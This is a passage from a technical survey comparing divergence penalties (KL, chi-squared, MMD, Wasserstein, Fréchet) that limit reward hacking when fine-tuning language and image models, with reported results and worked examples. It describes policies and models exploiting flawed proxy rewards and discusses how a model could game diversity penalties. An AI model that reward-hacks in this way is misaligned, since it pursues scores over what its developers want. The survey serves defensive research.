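Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in the traffic and insulin simulators and in three other settings. In the insulin simulator, the proxy gives more weight to the cost of insulin than to the patient's health. In a pandemic simulator, the proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns. In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered. For the fifth task, they fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B, a small language model, using a 70-million-parameter reward model as the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter one as the true reward.

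The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, in thousands for traffic and insulin. Higher is better throughout.

| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
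| KL on states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| Chi-squared on states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Unpenalised training led to reward hacking in every environment. Moving the penalty from actions to occupancy measures made more difference than the choice between KL and chi-squared. In the pandemic and insulin simulators, action penalties did no better than the base policy, within the variation between runs, while every occupancy penalty improved on it. Chi-squared did better than KL in all four comparisons on states and actions together, but KL did better in two of the four on states alone. KL's largest advantage was in the tomato world, where it beat the policy trained on the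 true reward, so that policy's performance is not a reliable upper limit.

Each entry uses the coefficient that gave the highest true reward, which a developer could not identify in practice. A wide range of working coefficients may therefore matter more than the best result. For the language model, the best results were nearly equal, at 16.94 ± 0.07 for chi-squared and 16.81 ± 0.27 for KL. But chi-squared beat the base model at all five coefficients from 0.0008 to 0.08, while KL did so only at 0.025 and 0.08. At a coefficient of 0.008, the KL runs had a median of 12.73, well below the base model.

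A separate judge, GPT-4o-mini, compared the replies with the base model's. The median win rate was 52.8% for chi-squared and 51.5% for KL. Win rates for the chi-squared runs ranged from 52.0% to 54.0%, while the worst KL run won 11.9% of the time. That run was a clear case of reward hacking, even though it used the best KL coefficient.

In this test, Laidlaw and colleagues added the K3 estimator to the training loss instead of subtracting a KL penalty from the reward, which is the standard method. Shah and colleagues showed that, on fresh samples, K3's average gradient in the loss is that of forward KL. By the same calculation, the chi-squared term that Laidlaw and colleagues used has the gradient of forward KL plus half of chi-squared. The language-model results therefore show what chi-squared adds to forward KL, which is the weakest of the three penalties against rare exploits. They are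 weaker evidence of how chi-squared compares with a KL penalty subtracted from the reward.

### Training directly on preferences

The formula for the optimum also works in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x) = β·f′(p(x)/q(x)) + λ,

so any fine-tuned model implies a reward function for which it is optimal. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses this relation for the KL penalty to train a language model on pairs of replies without a separate reward model. It assumes that people prefer reply a to reply b with probability 1/(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))), substitutes the implied rewards, and makes the observed choices as probable as possible. Because only the difference in rewards matters, λ cancels.

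In *Beyond Reverse KL*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) extend DPO to other divergences by replacing the logarithm with f′. The resulting method, f-DPO, covers forward KL, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and intermediate cases. They report a trade-off between alignment with people's preferences and variety, with the usual KL favouring alignment. The method requires f′ to be undefined at zero, which rules out chi-squared. With chi-squared, the optimal model can give an output zero probability, and that output's reward could then be anything below some threshold, so it can't be recovered from the model.

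*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) adds half the chi-squared divergence to the KL divergence, which gives f′(w) = w + log w. The logarithm keeps every probability above zero, and the linear term controls the outputs that have become much more common. Applying this to DPO requires changing one line of code and clipping extreme values. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimum increases no output's probability by more than a factor of roughly 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) for KL.

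Huang and colleagues' theory explains why chi-squared suits a learned reward. Suppose a reward model has mean squared error ε² on the base model's replies. Its average error on another model's replies is at most about √((1 + χ²)·ε²), where χ² measures how far that model is from the base. Limiting chi-squared therefore limits how much the reward model's accuracy can deteriorate as the language model changes. They use this to prove that their method needs roughly C/δ² comparisons to come within δ of any chosen model's true reward, where C is 1 plus that model's chi-squared divergence from the base model. DPO can need enough data to cover every model it might produce. The guarantee assumes that each reply has a single underlying score. They prove that no algorithm can achieve such a guarantee if preferences can be circular, with a beating b, b beating c and c beating a.

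In one of the paper's examples, the base model gives reply A half the time, replies B and C 0.5% of the time each, and D otherwise. A has a true reward of 0.5, B of 1, and C and D of 0. With 100 comparisons, there is a 13% chance that B and C never appear in the data, and the reward model may then mistake C for the best reply. If it does, a model trained with a KL penalty at β = 0.1 gives C 60% of the time and has an average true reward of 0.20, below the base model's 0.255. With the combined penalty, the trained model gives C only 3% of the time and averages 0.47. Tuning β raises the average under the KL penalty to at most about 0.42.

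The combined penalty is better here only in the worst case. If the reward model had happened to favour B, the KL-penalised model would have scored 0.80 at β = 0.1, and the model with the combined penalty 0.50. Averaged over the two cases, the results are almost the same. The combined penalty limits how much probability the model puts on replies that the data give no information about.

In an experiment on summarising Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, GPT-4o compared the summaries with a baseline. The win rates were:

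| β | Passes through the data | Combined penalty | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

In the first row, which uses DPO's usual settings, the difference is within the margin of error. With long training or a small β, the combined penalty performs much better than KL alone. But at the same β it is always stricter than KL, because it is the KL penalty plus an extra term. The table therefore shows that the new method tolerates a poor choice of β, but not how much it would improve on a well-tuned DPO.

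### The obstacle for diffusion models

These methods do not transfer easily to diffusion models because f-divergences generally lack KL's chain rule, as Tang points out. The penalty at one step therefore depends on all the other steps.

Chi-squared divergence can be hard to estimate for models that generate samples in many steps. Suppose fine-tuning shifts each of 50 Gaussian steps by half a standard deviation. The KL divergence is 0.125 nats per step, which adds up to 6.25 nats. For chi-squared, 1 + χ² multiplies across steps and reaches e^12.5, or about 270,000. This is the average, over the fine-tuned model's paths, of the ratio of each path's probability under the fine-tuned model to its probability under the original. A typical path has a ratio of only about 500, so the average depends on very rare paths, and a training batch would almost never contain enough of them to estimate it.

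Tang's solution is to keep the KL penalty and change the reward. He replaces r with

r_f = log( (f′)⁻¹(r/β) )

and fine-tunes with a KL penalty whose coefficient is 1. The exponential tilt undoes the logarithm, so the optimum is the base distribution reweighted by (f′)⁻¹(r/β) and then normalised. Any method for KL-penalised fine-tuning can reach it, including adjoint matching if the new reward is differentiable.

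This differs slightly from the optimum under the f-divergence penalty in where λ appears. The correct formula subtracts λ from the reward before applying (f′)⁻¹. Wang and colleagues had written the optimum with a normalising constant outside that function, and Tang corrects them. The two forms agree for KL, because subtracting a constant inside an exponential is the same as dividing by one outside it. For other divergences they generally differ, and r/β may be outside the range of f′. Tang knowingly adopts the uncorrected form as a new definition of fine-tuning, since λ is difficult to find in practice.

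The effect of this substitution depends on the divergence. For half of chi-squared, the new reward is log(1 + r/β), which compresses high scores. With β = 1, the exploit's lead over a good output in the three-outcome example shrinks from 4 to 1.1. The result is the exact chi-squared optimum for a larger coefficient, β plus the base model's average reward. The substitution is therefore harmless in itself, but it makes the strength of the penalty depend on where the reward scale has its zero. Adding 10 to every score raises the effective coefficient by 10, although it would have no effect under a true chi-squared penalty.

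The substitution fails for forward KL. The correct weight, β/(λ − r), rises with the reward, but when rewards are positive, Tang's definition gives a weight proportional to 1/r, so an output with twice another's reward becomes half as likely relative to the base model. To correct this, a developer would have to subtract from every reward a constant larger than the highest reward.

Tang does not test any of these rewards on an image model. He also leaves open whether some control problem could produce the exact f-divergence optimum, and whether penalising the f-divergence between whole paths could produce his modified optimum.

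## Penalising the generated distribution directly

An f-divergence depends on how much fine-tuning has changed the probability of each output, which is hard to calculate for an image model. Some other measures of the difference between two distributions need only samples from each. A developer can generate images with the fine-tuned model and the base model and penalise the difference between the two sets. This works regardless of how the models generate images.

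### What a velocity penalty measures

In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (October 2026), Passaro, Lee and colleagues object to the usual penalty on the squared change in velocity because it constrains how a model makes its samples, while developers want to preserve properties of the finished images. In the earlier example, where cats and dogs swap starting noises, the model makes its samples differently but the distribution of finished images stays the same.

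The objection is weaker at the exact optimum under a path KL penalty, because that optimum leaves the routes to each image unchanged. Passaro and colleagues show that adding a penalty on the final distribution does not change this. Rerouting matters more during training, and when the velocity penalty is only loosely related to KL. Such loosely related penalties are common in fast RL methods that train the velocity field on blends of finished images and fresh noise, with time weights that developers choose for convenience.

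### The Wasserstein distance

An earlier attempt to penalise the final distribution came from Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization*. They chose the squared Wasserstein-2 distance,

W₂²(p, q) = min over pairings of E‖x − y‖²,

where a pairing matches samples x from the fine-tuned model p with samples y from the base model q. If cats and dogs have only swapped starting noises, the best pairing matches cats with cats and dogs with dogs, so the distance is zero.

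Finding the best pairing is intractable for an image model, so they derive an upper bound that differs only in its constant from the one by Liu, Xiao and colleagues:

W₂² ≤ e^(2L) · ∫₀¹ E‖v_fine-tuned − v_base‖² dt.

Here L again limits how quickly the base velocity can vary. The bound comes from starting both models from the same noise and following the two paths. At each moment, the gap between the paths grows no faster than the difference between the models' velocities at the fine-tuned sample, plus L times the current gap. Adding this up over time limits the distance between the two finished images. The best pairing of images gives a distance no larger than pairing them by shared starting noise.

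The right-hand side is easy to compute during training, but apart from the constant it is the squared velocity penalty again. In the example of the swapped cats and dogs, W₂ is zero while the bound is large. ORW-CFM-W2 is therefore open to the same objection, even though it is named after W₂. Its penalty is the quadratic case of the norm penalties discussed earlier as transport costs.

### Collapse without the penalty

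In ORW-CFM-W2, the model repeatedly trains on its own images, giving each one a weight of exp(τ · reward), where τ sets how strongly training favours high scores. The loss adds α times the squared change in velocity. Fan, Shen and colleagues prove that without this second term, if the model fits its weighted images perfectly in every round, its distribution after N rounds is proportional to

q(x) · exp(N · τ · r(x)).

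This is the exponential tilt with β = 1/(Nτ), and it compounds in the same way as reference resets. With τ = 1, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies one image's probability relative to another's by 2.7 after 10 rounds and by 148 after 50. If a single image has the highest reward, its probability eventually approaches 1.

Their corresponding formula for penalised training has a weaker basis, because it assumes that a high training loss on an image lowers that image's probability just as a negative reward would. The experiments are better evidence. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 on CLIP's score for how well an image matches its prompt, and added the penalty to two other methods that learn from self-generated images, RAFT and ReFT:

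| Method | Proxy reward, no penalty | Proxy reward, penalty | Diversity, no penalty | Diversity, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.69 | – | 4.78 | – |
| ORW-CFM | 33.63 | 35.46 | 3.47 | 4.21 |
| RAFT | 29.30 | 30.88 | 2.05 | 2.81 |
| ReFT | 29.32 | 32.03 | 3.26 | 3.63 |

The penalty raised both reward and diversity for all three methods. But each figure averages only 64 samples, both measures rely on CLIP, and the comparison includes no separate measure of quality. In the earlier comparison, where this method was the fixed-penalty baseline, Stable Diffusion 3 lost 24% of its diversity, twice the share it lost here.

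The penalty's effective strength depends on where zero falls on the reward scale, as it does with Tang's substitute for a chi-squared penalty. With the published settings of τ = 0.1 and α = 1, CLIP scores between 29 and 35 give the reward term weights between 18 and 33. Adding 10 to every score would multiply those weights by 2.7 and leave the penalty's weight at 1.

### Turning drift into a reward

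Passaro and colleagues avoid the detour through velocities with a method called Distributional Functional Rewards (DFR). Training aims to maximise

expected reward − λ · R(p) − β · KL(p ‖ q),

where R(p) is a measure of drift or lost variety over the whole output distribution. An expected reward is easy to optimise because each image has its own score. R(p) has no such scores, since the effect of one more dog on variety depends on how many dogs the model already draws.

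The solution is to ask how R would change if the model generated a particular image slightly more often. If the distribution changes from p to p + εη, where η adds up to zero, then for small ε

R(p + εη) ≈ R(p) + ε · Σ η(x) · g(x; p).

The function g is the first variation of R, which plays the role of a gradient for a function of a distribution. Its negative serves as an extra reward:

effective reward = r(x) − λ · g(x; p).

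If R is convex, meaning that its value for a mixture of two distributions is at most the average of its values for the two, the whole problem has one optimum. This optimum is an exponential tilt with the effective reward in place of r. The effective reward depends on the optimal distribution, so the formula doesn't give the answer directly. Training instead recalculates the extra reward from the current model's images in each round.

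The RL update uses the extra reward only as a number for each image, so it needs no gradient through R or any network that R uses. The method can therefore use rewards that have no gradient, such as text accuracy.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares how far apart samples are within each distribution and between the two. The version in DFR is

MMD²(p, q) = E ρ(x, y) − ½ · E ρ(x, x′) − ½ · E ρ(y, y′),

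where x and x′ are independent samples from the fine-tuned model, y and y′ are independent samples from the base model, and ρ(x, y) = ‖x − y‖^b with b between 0 and 2. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Passaro and colleagues use b = 1.75 and measure distances in the image model's own compressed representation. At b = 2 the formula would reduce to the squared distance between the two average images, and a model could lose all its variety around that average without any penalty.

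To find the first variation, add a little probability at x. The first term of MMD² then changes in proportion to the average of ρ(x, y). The second changes in proportion to the average of ρ(x, x′), because x can be either member of a pair and the factor of 2 cancels the ½. The third term does not change. The extra reward is therefore

E ρ(x, x′) − E ρ(x, y),

with x fixed and the averages taken over the other samples. An image earns more if it is far from the fine-tuned model's other images, which counteracts collapse, and less if it is far from the base model's images, which limits drift.

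Suppose the base model generates cats and dogs equally often, all cats are alike, all dogs are alike, and ρ between a cat and a dog is 1. If the fine-tuned model generates a dog with probability s, then MMD² = (s − ½)². The extra reward is ½ − s for a dog and s − ½ for a cat. At s = 0.9, this is −0.4 for each dog and +0.4 for each cat.

As before, the proxy scores dogs higher by 1 and β = 1, so the KL penalty alone gives 73% dogs. Adding the MMD reward lowers this to 66% at λ = 1 and 54% at λ = 10. Unlike KL, MMD takes the similarity between outputs into account. If the two kinds of output were a dog and a slightly brighter dog, with ρ = 0.01, the higher-scoring kind would still make up 72% of outputs at λ = 10.

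### Fréchet distance and DreamSim diversity

The Fréchet distance first converts images to features with a pretrained encoder, then compares the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the features:

‖μ_p − μ_q‖² + tr( Σ_p + Σ_q − 2(Σ_q^½ Σ_p Σ_q^½)^½ ).

For a single feature with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the Fréchet distance between distributions p and q is (μ_p − μ_q)² + (σ_p − σ_q)². FID measures this distance from real photographs, whereas DFR measures it from the base model's images. If fine-tuning has halved the spread of a feature without moving its mean, the extra reward for an image with feature value f is (f − μ_p)², so images far from the average earn more. The distance is zero between any two distributions with the same means and covariances, even if only one of them has separate clusters.

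DreamSim diversity is one minus the average cosine similarity between the DreamSim features of pairs of images generated from the same prompt. The extra reward for an image is the negative of its average similarity to the model's other images. This measure does not use the base model, so it encourages any kind of variety.

### Tests at matched reward

Passaro and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval and text accuracy. They added each extra reward to RAM, a fast RL method that already has a velocity penalty with coefficient β. DFR keeps that penalty for stability and to limit drift, so the experiments test the extra rewards alongside a velocity penalty, not as a replacement for it.

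They first tuned RAM alone, trying β from 1 to 4 on GenEval and from 2 to 6 on text accuracy. They ran every setting with three random seeds and evaluated the first checkpoint that reached a given proxy reward. To measure drift, they computed the Fréchet distance between 64 fine-tuned and 64 base images for each prompt, using the Inception features of standard FID. To measure diversity, they used a DreamSim encoder that none of the methods had trained on. The table gives results at a proxy reward of 0.96:

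| Task and penalty | β | Drift | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval, base model | – | – | 0.302 |
| Velocity only | 2 | 119.9 | 0.174 |
| Velocity and MMD | 2 | 110.8 | 0.196 |
| Velocity and Fréchet | 2 | 112.0 | 0.193 |
| Velocity and DreamSim | 2 | 114.5 | 0.225 |
| Text accuracy, base model | – | – | 0.258 |
| Velocity only | 4 | 138.0 | 0.185 |
| Velocity only | 5 | 136.8 | 0.192 |
| Velocity and MMD | 4 | 124.9 | 0.197 |
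| Velocity and Fréchet | 4 | 121.5 | 0.213 |
| Velocity and DreamSim | 5 | 136.1 | 0.224 |

As expected from their formulas, DreamSim increased diversity the most, while MMD and the Fréchet distance, which pull images towards the base model's, reduced drift the most. The largest gains were 29% more diversity, with DreamSim on GenEval, and 12% less drift, with the Fréchet reward on text accuracy. MMD reduced drift about as much as the Fréchet distance without needing a separate encoder.

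The results on GenEval depend somewhat on the chosen threshold. RAM alone reached 0.96 on all three seeds only at β = 2. At a threshold of 0.95, β = 3 also qualified, with a drift of 113.2. The DFR versions ranged from 111.0 to 114.6, a difference within the variation between seeds, but they were still more diverse, at 0.199 to 0.218 against 0.184 for RAM alone. The search covered only whole numbers, so a β between 2 and 3 might have narrowed the gap at 0.96. DFR also has a second coefficient to tune, λ, which was 0.55 on GenEval and 1.5 on text accuracy for MMD, and 3 and 4 for DreamSim.

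Each training step took at most 9% longer than with RAM alone, but some versions also needed more steps. Reaching a text accuracy of 0.96 took 1% longer with DreamSim, 22% longer with MMD and 32% longer with the Fréchet distance than with RAM at β = 5.

The best version recovered only part of the lost diversity. On GenEval, diversity was a quarter below the base model's level with the DreamSim reward, compared with 42% below with RAM alone.

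The tests give little evidence that DFR protects true reward. On text accuracy, RAM at β = 2 had an ImageReward of 0.55, well below the base model's 1.00, which is a sign of reward hacking. Raising β to 4 was enough to bring it up to 1.06, and adding MMD at the same β did not change it.

As in the earlier PickScore run without a penalty, ImageReward did not reflect mode collapse. In the first 30 steps of a GenEval run at β = 1, the ImageReward score rose from 0.84 to 1.12 while diversity fell from 0.302 to 0.179. Training on more scorers did not prevent the loss of diversity. A version of DiffusionNFT trained on preference scores as well as GenEval was no more diverse than one trained on GenEval alone (0.102 against 0.109).

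### Flow Density Control

DFR changes the penalty but still maximises average reward. De Santi, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025), in *Flow Density Control*, let both parts of the objective vary:

F(p) − α · D(p ‖ q),

where F is any measure of how useful the output distribution is, and D is any divergence from the base model. F can be the average reward, the average over only the worst or best few percent of outputs, or the entropy, which measures how spread out the outputs are. D can be KL, a Rényi divergence (a family related to KL that can weigh large probability ratios more heavily), an optimal transport distance such as Wasserstein, or MMD.

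The algorithm reduces this to a series of ordinary KL-penalised problems:

1. Compute the first variation of the whole objective at the current model.
2. Treat it as a reward and fine-tune with a KL penalty towards the current model, using a method such as adjoint matching.
3. Repeat from the new model.

The KL reference moves each round, as it does with reference resets. Here, though, the penalty that pulls the model towards the base model is part of the objective, so it keeps its full strength across rounds. The moving KL term only limits how far the model can change in each round.

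Unlike DFR, adjoint matching needs the gradient of the first variation with respect to the image. For the worst-case objective, this gradient is the reward gradient for images in the worst few percent and zero for all others. For entropy, it comes from the score that a diffusion model already learns. For the Wasserstein-1 distance, which averages distances instead of squared distances, developers train a separate network to distinguish the two distributions. Of the listed measures, only the Rényi divergence requires estimating an image's probability.

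If the objective is concave and every round is solved exactly, the shortfall from the optimum after K rounds is at most a constant times KL(optimum ‖ base)/K. When the rounds are noisy and biased, De Santi and colleagues prove convergence only to a stationary point, and only if the bias disappears over time.

The paper's clearest test of a different penalty uses points in the plane, with a reward for moving up and to the right. One Wasserstein-1 penalty penalised vertical movement more heavily than horizontal movement, and the points moved mostly to the right, as intended. At the same average reward of 35.0, the fine-tuned distribution was 1.95 from the base by that measure, compared with 4.67 for adjoint matching with a KL penalty. This shows that the algorithm can follow a chosen notion of distance, but the KL method had no information about which direction was penalised more heavily.

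The other experiments change the objective more than the penalty. In another plane example, the average cost of the worst 1% of outputs was 262.5 for the base model, 288.2 after adjoint matching and 90.0 after Flow Density Control. In a molecule-design task, optimising for the best 0.2% of molecules raised their average score to 41.8, compared with 39.7 for adjoint matching, but the average over all molecules was lower (27.5 against 29.1). The image test fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 to produce more varied bridge designs, but it kept a KL penalty and compared the result only with the base model. De Santi and colleagues leave open how much the wider choice of objectives and divergences helps in practice.

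Some of these objectives would make hacking worse when the reward is learned. Exploits score highly, so optimising the best few percent of outputs would favour them. Optimising the worst few percent would not remove them, because it targets only outputs with low proxy rewards.

### Small samples and rare outputs

Penalties on the whole distribution rely on estimates from small groups of images. DFR generates 24 images per prompt, so it compares each image with 23 others. In the cat-and-dog example, if the true share of dogs is 60%, an estimate from 23 images has a standard error of 10 percentage points, as large as the shift from 50%. The MMD reward also uses only eight base-model images per prompt. When the true share is 50%, eight images include at least six dogs about 14% of the time. If training kept the same eight throughout, the error would not average out, and the penalty would pull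 the model towards the wrong balance.

The Fréchet distance needs even more data because it compares covariances. Passaro and colleagues therefore pool feature statistics across prompts and average them over roughly the last 20 training steps, or about 23,000 images, some of which come from outdated versions of the model. They also shrink the covariance estimates slightly towards a simpler form, because the reward formula magnifies errors in directions where features vary little. The pooled measure is not convex, so the theory no longer guarantees a single optimum.

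Small groups do little to protect rare kinds of output. If the base model produces some style once in 100 images, 79% of 24-image groups will contain no example of it.

MMD has another weakness against rare exploits, which more samples would not fix. With two kinds of output, MMD equals ρ times the squared change in their shares, regardless of their initial shares. Raising an exploit from 0.1% to 3% therefore adds the same penalty as raising dogs from 50% to 52.9%, if the distances are equal. KL and chi-squared penalise the first change far more, which is a reason to keep a KL or velocity penalty alongside MMD, as DFR does.

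### Can a model game the penalty?

An encoder-based penalty preserves only the features that the encoder detects. If the encoder barely responds to duplicated fingers, a model can start drawing them with almost no penalty. The MMD version avoids a separate encoder, but distances in the compressed representation may not match what people notice. For example, moving an object slightly can change many of the stored values.

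The extra reward is also a proxy that training optimises, so a model could exploit it. The DreamSim reward is the most vulnerable to this because it rewards any difference between images, even when it comes from irrelevant backgrounds or distortions. MMD and the Fréchet distance partly prevent this by also penalising images that differ from the base model's.

The text-accuracy results allow a rough check of whether diversity gains extend beyond the encoder used in training. The DreamSim reward used one encoder, and Passaro and colleagues measured diversity with both that encoder and another. At β = 5, adding the reward raised diversity by 22% on the training encoder and by 17% on the other, so most of the gain carried over. However, diversity finished 16% above the base model's level on the training encoder and 13% below it on the other. A developer who measured diversity only with the training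 encoder would have concluded that fine-tuning had made the images more varied.

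## How to choose and compare penalties

A developer must choose a penalty's form and its coefficient. The form determines which changes the penalty discourages more than others. If it penalises the likely exploit only lightly, blocking that exploit requires a coefficient so large that it also blocks useful changes.

### Matching the form to the likely error

If the main worry is a rare output with a huge score, a chi-squared penalty is a natural choice, alone or added to KL, because it limits how much more common any output can become. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a study of language models trained against imperfect checkers, points out that a KL penalty keeps exploits rare only if they are rare in the base model and the divergence stays small. If the base model produces exploits once in 1,000 outputs, a model within 0.1 nats of it can produce them up to 3.7% of the time, and a model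 within 1 nat up to 22%.

To stop drift between modes, the penalty has to reflect how similar two outputs are. MMD does this for images, and putting extra weight on the early sampling steps has a similar effect. For language models, *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL divergence between next-token distributions with a Wasserstein distance. The penalty for moving probability from one token to another grows with the distance between their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. Replacing "cat" with "kitten" therefore incurs a smaller penalty than replacing it with "table".

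Small changes that fool the scorer are harder to prevent. Transport costs penalise them only lightly, as do penalties that are weak in the late steps. The gradient penalty of Ackermann and colleagues addresses them more directly. They argue that if the true reward varies smoothly, a proxy that gives very different scores to two nearly identical outputs must be wrong about at least one of them. Such pairs are rare around flat maxima of the proxy. The proof assumes continuous outputs with Gaussian noise, so it does not strictly cover text. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* adds that the gradient measures how sensitive the reward is to the model's weights, not whether the answers are correct.

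Drift can build up slowly over training or over an agent's actions. A penalty with a fixed reference model limits drift over training, while trust regions and frequent reference resets let it accumulate. For an agent that takes many actions, penalising occupancy measures works better than penalising each action separately.

The table compares the main families. T marks a proof or direct calculation, E an experiment, and I an inference that no experiment has tested directly.

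| Penalty | Expensive changes | Cheap changes | Optimum | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | Producing what the base model almost never produces (T) | Making rare outputs common when their scores are high (T) | Exponential tilt (T) | One extra run of the base network per step (T) |
| Power of the control norm, without noise | Moving a sample far from where the base model would take it (I) | Small changes that mislead the scorer (I) | Formula for the control, given the adjoint (T) | Backward pass through the trained steps; the power adds almost nothing (E) |
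| KL with extra weight on early steps | Changing coarse content (E) | Changing details (T) | Explicit for a step-shaped weight (T) | Same as unweighted adjoint matching (T) |
| KL on suspicious images only | Producing images that the proxy ranks above other scorers (T) | Exploits that all the scorers rate highly (I) | Unknown | Two more scorers per image (T) |
| Chi-squared | Making rare outputs much more common (T) | Dropping some outputs altogether (T) | Linear reweighting with a floor at zero (T) | Simple for single replies (T), hard for many-step image models (I) |
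| MMD | Changing the shares of dissimilar outputs (T) | Raising a rare exploit to a few percent (T) | A tilt whose reward depends on the optimum itself (T) | At most 9% more time per step (E) |
| Wasserstein distance between tokens | Switching to tokens with distant embeddings (T) | Switching to tokens with close embeddings, which can include opposites (I) | No explicit formula | 2.5% more time per step (E) |
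| Size of the training gradient | Settling on sharp peaks of the reward (E) | Settling on broad peaks where the proxy is wrong (I) | Unknown | About 1% more time per step (E) |

The last figure is low because generating replies takes most of the time. In one mathematics experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, generation took 7.4 seconds per step, while the gradient penalty lengthened the update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds.

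### A rule for the coefficient

The theorem on correlated proxies implies a specific coefficient. Laidlaw and colleagues rearrange their lower bound into an objective to maximise:

proxy reward − λ · √χ², with λ = σ · √(1 − c²).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward over the base model's outputs, and c is its correlation with the true reward over the same outputs. The penalty coefficient λ multiplies the square root of the chi-squared divergence. A perfect proxy needs no penalty, and λ approaches σ as c approaches zero.

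In the three-outcome example, σ is 0.336 and c is 0.56, so λ = 0.336 × 0.827 = 0.28. At the optimum, 94.2% of outputs are good and 5.8% are exploits. The average true reward is 0.65, compared with 0.094 for the base model. If the developer misjudges the correlation, the result changes as follows:

| Assumed correlation | λ | Exploits | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.32 | 5.0% | 0.70 |
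| 0.56 (correct) | 0.28 | 5.8% | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 16.8% | −0.01 |

The guarantee against reward hacking still holds if the assumed correlation is too low, because the penalty is then stricter. If the assumed correlation is too high, the guarantee no longer holds, and in this case the model ends up worse than the base model.

Liu, Sun and Zheng suggest estimating the correlation c by measuring the true reward on a sample of the base model's outputs and calculating a confidence interval. With 100 outputs and a measured correlation of 0.56, the standard 95% interval runs from 0.41 to 0.68.

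This method can fail when exploits are rare. In the three-outcome example, a sample of 100 outputs has a 90% chance of containing no exploits. The proxy is correct on everything else, so the correlation measured on such a sample would be 1. The rule would then set λ to zero, and the developer would train without a penalty even though the exploits make one necessary.

The rule has also worked poorly in practice. Liu, Sun and Zheng used it to set the coefficient for ORPO, the method of Laidlaw and colleagues, in the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato simulators. They tried nine assumed correlations from 0.1 to 0.9, a range over which λ changes by a factor of only 2.3. The trained policy earned more true reward than the base policy in 15 of the 36 cases. At an assumed correlation of 0.1, the most cautious setting, it earned less than the base policy in all four simulators.

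If the true correlations were at least 0.1, exact training could not have done that, because the base policy scores zero on the objective and a policy that scores above zero is guaranteed to improve. The fault probably lies in the training, especially in the discriminator that estimates the chi-squared divergence. Liu, Sun and Zheng found that the original ORPO gives the discriminator too few updates to become accurate.

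### Optimising against the worst plausible reward

In April 2026, Liu, Sun and Zheng proposed a robust version of this approach. It trains the policy to do well in the worst case among all reward functions that have correlation c with the proxy.

As before, rescale both rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, and call the proxy P. Every candidate for the true reward then has the form

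c · P + √(1 − c²) · Z,

where Z also has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with P. If the new policy's average of P is m, the worst possible Z has an average of −√(χ² − m²). Training therefore maximises

c · m − √(1 − c²) · √(χ² − m²).

ORPO penalises the whole divergence, including the part needed to raise the proxy reward. Subtracting m² from the divergence leaves only the part that the gain in proxy reward does not account for.

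In the three-outcome example, the robust objective gives an average true reward of 0.71 at any assumed correlation up to about 0.92, so a mistaken guess of 0.9 would do no harm. The example flatters the method, because with only three kinds of output there are just two candidates for Z. Results in the simulators and on a language model were mixed. The table gives true rewards, in thousands for insulin:

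| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Tomatoes | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −1,004 | −12.0 | −79.7 | 5.96 | 15.97 |
| ORPO | −666 | −12.8 | −49.7 | 9.10 | 16.51 |
| ORPO, better-trained discriminator | −799 | −11.1 | −48.3 | 7.96 | – |
| Robust | −750 | −11.0 | −48.2 | 8.24 | 16.32 |
| Robust, known features | −675 | −9.9 | – | – | – |

The robust method beat ORPO on the pandemic and insulin tasks, but nearly all of that gain came from a better-trained discriminator. It did worse than ORPO on the other three tasks. The method in the last row assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as commute time and acceleration. This assumption rules out implausible candidates for the true reward, and the method gave the best result on the pandemic task.

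The robust method has a much larger advantage on the worst-case reward, which is what it optimises. In the traffic simulator with c = 0.3, its worst case was −268 standard deviations of the base policy's reward, compared with about −51,000 for ORPO. But the base policy scores zero on this measure, so by the method's own criterion, keeping the base policy would have been safer than training.

Choosing c remains a problem. When it is unknown, Liu, Sun and Zheng suggest starting with a moderate value, because 0.3 to 0.4 worked well on the traffic and tomato tasks. But on their other two simulators, those values gave true rewards well below the base policy's, at about −19 on the pandemic task and between −118 and −114 on the insulin task.

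*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues more broadly for correcting the reward itself. A KL penalty only shrinks the region in which the model maximises a flawed proxy. A developer can combine the two approaches by optimising a corrected reward with a penalty.

### The cost of tuning

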